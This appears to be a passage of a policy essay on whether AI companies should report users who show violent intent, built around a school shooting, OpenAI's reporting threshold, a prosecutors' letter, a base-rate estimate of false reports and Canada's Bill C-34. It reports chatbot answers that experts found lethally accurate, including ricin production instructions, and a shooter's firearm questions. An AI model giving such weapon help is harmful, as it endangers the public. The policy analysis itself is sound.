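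It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed. According to *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, authorities say that she plotted the attack for months using ChatGPT. But in October the FBI arrested a Washington State resident for allegedly advising and paying her, and its complaint describes daily conversations on the messaging platform Discord without mentioning ChatGPT. The resident has pleaded not guilty. The complaint also alleges that in the attack she used some of the guns and accessories she had described on Discord, which included printed parts. If so, ChatGPT's advice may have had a physical effect, though she may also have had a human adviser.

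British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province accuses them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting and selling a defective product, and wants compensation that would help pay for a new school. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes its allegation that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", which nobody can fully test. The law professor Robert Diab, who opposes mandatory reporting, points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew a great deal. He notes that officers had answered several mental-health calls at the shooter's home, that doctors had hospitalized her against her will more than once, and that the police had seized guns from the household, whose lawful owner then petitioned to get them back.

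This weakens the province's claim without refuting it. Officers knew about her crises but apparently didn't know she had been describing a shooting at a mall. Knowing this might have changed how they dealt with the guns in the house.

### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, the company would have referred the June account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged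 for safety reasons*). Altman apologized to the town in April. In September, Solomon's office still thought it was too early to call the changes sufficient.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags conversations, and trained employees decide whether each one breaks the rules or suggests that the user may commit violence. Investigators examine the most serious cases using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

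The word "imminent" is still a problem. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so the danger in June 2025 was not imminent in any ordinary sense. OpenAI can refer such a case only by reading the word loosely, and later reviewers could return to the strict reading without telling anyone.

### The questions about pathogens and poisons

The imminence test fits biological weapons even less well, because making one could take months. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into users who had asked chatbots about biological agents and poisons. According to Herald Business, experts in biology and terrorism read ChatGPT conversations for the Journal and found some answers lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. Users had asked about spreading pathogens through the air and about a measles strain that would resist the vaccine.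 One answer gave detailed instructions for producing ricin, a plant toxin. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police.

OpenAI responded that its safeguards had become "significantly stronger", that it trains its models to refuse such requests and that it tests every model before release. It also told the Journal that it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK. In these replies, OpenAI did not explain why a request for a vaccine-resistant virus should fall below that threshold.

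The experts judged only the text of the answers, and in the Boston laboratory trial most novices with AI failed even when they had every material they needed. The Journal's findings are therefore better evidence that the refusals failed than that these users were close to having a weapon. The findings still matter for reporting, because a supplier of laboratory equipment or a police force might want to know that someone asked how to spread a pathogen, even if the answer was poor. But the user could also be a novelist, a nervous parent or a researcher testing the chatbot's safeguards, and a company that bans the account without asking won't find out which.

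### What the prosecutors want

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, an American coalition, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. Twenty-one prosecutors signed, among them all five New York City district attorneys. They asked for five safeguards, which WSOC-TV describes as follows:

- Chatbots should not provide information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to modify a firearm illegally, buy one without a background check or build one that police can't trace.
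- If a user who is interested in firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by reframing the conversation.
- People should review high-risk conversations about firearms.
- Companies should refer serious threats to the police or to mental-health crisis teams.
- Companies should publish their firearm safety policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs.

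The letter has no legal force. The three cases it cites, two of them suicides, are not enough to show that many platforms "continually neglect" clear warning signs, as it claims. Prosecutors see the cases in which a company missed something and are less likely to notice a referral that worked.

The crisis protocol is better targeted than a general block on information about guns. The first firearms question that Mother Jones quotes from the shooter's chats was about how to test whether a magazine feeds rounds properly, which any hunter might ask. It became alarming when combined with what she had written about killing people. A rule that requires both a firearms question and signs of violent intent would not affect the hunter.

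Human review would not have been enough in her case, since employees reviewed the June account but did not refer it to the police. The letter criticizes OpenAI for having no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but this is its own rule, which it can change or misapply without penalty.

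### Why most reports would be false

Whether a reporting duty is workable depends largely on how many harmless people it would catch. Every number in the following example is assumed:

- A country has 50 million chatbot users, and ten of them are planning a serious attack this year.
- An automated detector flags 90% of the attackers.
- It wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000 over the year.
- Trained reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the real ones.

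The share of reports that concern a real attacker is

(d × A) / (d × A + f × H)

where A is the number of attackers, H the number of harmless users, d the share of attackers flagged and f the share of harmless users flagged.

| | Attackers | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | about 50 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 50,000 |
| Left after human review | 8 | about 500 |

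If the company sent every flag to the police, about one report in 5,600 would concern an attacker. For half the reports to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 5.6 million, and no detector of violent intent is likely to be that accurate.

With human review, about one report in 63 would identify a real plot. Many people would accept 63 careful inquiries for the police to learn of one, and some of the other 62 might uncover a person who needs help. Review would also be affordable, since 50,000 flags at 15 minutes each would take 12,500 hours, or about seven full-time employees.

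The result depends heavily on the reviewers. If they dismissed only 90% of the false flags, about 5,000 harmless people would remain and one report in 620 would be right. Diab's main argument is that reviewers will often judge badly because they see little more than fragments of text. Threat assessors normally consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and even health-care professionals find the task hard. A company that faced penalties only for missed threats would also tell its reviewers to dismiss fewer flags.

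Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. They have not proved that motive. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. Given the numbers, a company might fear having to report thousands of users, but that fear is partly misplaced because careful review would rule out most of those cases.

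### Four ways to decide who gets reported

Companies currently decide for themselves whether to report users. American law lets a provider disclose a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it, but does not oblige it to, as *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains. Diab would keep this arrangement and have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each provider, drawing on the police and mental-health experts. Discretion allows companies to correct a bad standard within weeks, but the company bears the burden of each report while strangers get the benefit. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, considers Tumbler Ridge an example of the risks of self-regulation, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

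A statute could define the threats that companies must report and penalize those that knowingly fail to do so. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity-law expert, thinks Canada could set such a baseline but that it would probably not differ much from the companies' own thresholds, CKOM reports. Even so, a statute would bind companies that have no policy, and a company could not quietly relax it.

A law could require a trained person to read every flagged conversation before the company closes the case. This would reduce false reports more than any other measure, but it wouldn't get information to the police unless the law also required companies to report. Employees would also read more private conversations.

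Companies could report to an independent office staffed by threat assessors, which would decide what to pass on. This office could notice that the same person had raised concerns at two different services, and could send a nurse or social worker instead of an armed officer. Diab objects that it would still work from partial information and depend on companies scanning everyone's conversations. The point about scanning is right, but OpenAI already does this. The point about partial information is weaker, because a public body could lawfully receive police records that a company can't see.

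### Therapists, banks and child abuse images

Other professions already report on the people they serve. The best-known American rule on violence comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student in California told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, and he killed her two months later. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states have since adopted a similar duty, while others allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

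If British Columbia wins its negligence claim, a court could give chatbot companies a duty like the one *Tarasoff* placed on therapists. The comparison supports a narrow duty, because a therapist is professionally trained, usually knows the patient's history and can ask follow-up questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read what a stranger typed. *Tarasoff* also shows that a report may not prevent violence, since the police had received one before the killing.

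Canada's Supreme Court considered similar facts in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a psychiatrist wanted to disclose an accused man's plans to kill. The court allowed disclosure when there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the harm would be death or serious injury, and the danger is imminent. It did not require a specific date, and said a threat could create a sense of urgency even if it might be carried out years later. A statute for chatbots could adopt that reading of "imminent" and avoid the difficulty with OpenAI's wording.

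| Who reports | To whom | What triggers the report | What the reporter knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Police or intended victim | Serious danger to another person | The patient's history, often over months |
| Bank | A financial intelligence agency | Suspicion of money laundering or another crime | The customer's identity and transactions |
| Online service | A child-protection clearinghouse | Apparent child abuse image | The image itself |
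| AI company, by choice | Police | The company's own test | Conversations and account details |

Banks have a much lower threshold, since they must report transactions they merely suspect. In Canada the reports go to FINTRAC, an agency that decides which ones to pass to the police. American banks and other financial businesses, including casinos and money-transfer firms, together file more than four million such reports a year. That volume is tolerable partly because a mistaken report usually doesn't disturb the customer. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about it, and analysts review it in an office. If every report brought an officer to the customer's door, few people would accept so low a threshold. The comparison therefore supports sending reports to a specialist body and keeping the first check away from the user's home.

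The closest precedent in the AI industry is the reporting of child abuse images, which companies already do in bulk. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The page gives no figure for referrals to the police over violence. The child abuse reports show that a company can run a large reporting system, but these images are themselves evidence of a crime, and software can recognize known ones by their digital fingerprints. Violent text is harder to judge, because a sentence about shooting people at school might come from a film script.

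American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse images they find but not to search for them, partly because a search that the government compels may have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment's rules on warrants. A duty to report only the threats a company knows about would discourage companies from reviewing conversations, as criminal offenses based on knowledge do. Requiring companies to look for threats would invite a constitutional challenge. Congress could lessen the problem by protecting companies that review conversations voluntarily from liability for honest mistakes.

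### Privacy and the police at the door

Soon after the shooting, OpenAI explained in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. OpenAI had a reputation to protect, but its point is sound. Someone who confides a violent thought to a chatbot with no intention of acting on it could face armed officers.

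Futurism collected related objections after OpenAI disclosed that it reports some users. A hoaxer could impersonate an enemy and type threats into ChatGPT so that the company sends the police, a form of swatting. Readers also objected to sending heavily armed officers, often untrained in calming people down, to a mental-health crisis. Prosecutors partly accept this second objection, since their letter lets companies refer a threat to a crisis team. The risk of hoaxes is a reason to check who controls an account before anyone visits an address, but a real emergency may not allow time for that.

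The law professor Michael Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a low reporting threshold would encourage surveillance. It would presumably also spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies carry nearly all written expression. He would judge a company by its processes and whether it followed them. Instead of a low threshold, he would make companies publish the standards they use to escalate a case and annual totals of what they disclose to the police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

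Reporting users could also reduce safety. Diab expects people to change what they tell a chatbot, or stop talking to it, once they believe that any remark could lead to a police report. Some of them would otherwise have received the number of a crisis line. Nobody has measured how many people would withdraw, and those who intend an attack have the strongest reason to be careful. A strict rule could therefore drive away the people who are easiest to help, while the most determined attackers move to an open model on their own computers, where no company can report them.

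These objections are strongest against automatic reporting and against reporting people only for the questions they ask. They are weaker against a duty to report that begins only after a trained reviewer has found a serious threat to other people, because the reviewer has already read the conversation and the report is the only further intrusion.

### British Columbia's case and the text of Bill C-34

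British Columbia wants the federal government to set a national threshold for reporting credible threats of violence. Its ministers argue that companies should not police themselves and that every AI company in Canada should follow the same rule. A province is poorly placed to impose such a threshold alone, because the same service operates across the country and criminal law is federal. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June, would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to cause serious harm, but would not require the company to tell anyone. The Government of British Columbia (2026) welcomed much of the bill but objected that it fell short of the province's request.

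The minister responsible, Marc Miller, defended the omission. In Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026), he called a duty to inform the authorities "a different step" and said that OpenAI had had a reporting protocol but "made an egregious human error". According to OpenAI's letter, however, its reviewers applied a threshold that the June account did not meet. The company has since changed the threshold. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the rule itself was at fault, and a legal threshold would address the problem more directly than Miller allowed.

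The bill still has no reporting duty. On 19 November, according to CityNews, the Commons heritage committee was still hearing witnesses, with amendments to follow. The bill remained in committee in early December. The committee could add a reporting duty by amendment, or the House or Senate could add one later.

A workable amendment would cover serious violence against other people and require a report only after a trained employee had judged the threat credible. It would replace "imminent" with a test of whether waiting would add to the danger, so that it also covered people slowly assembling a weapon. Reports would go to a triage office, or directly to the police when lives were at immediate risk. The law would penalize companies that ignored their reviewers' findings and protect those that made an honest mistake in reporting or not reporting a user. Each year, companies would publish how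 many conversations they reviewed and referred, and the police would publish how many referrals involved a real plan, a figure nobody has today.
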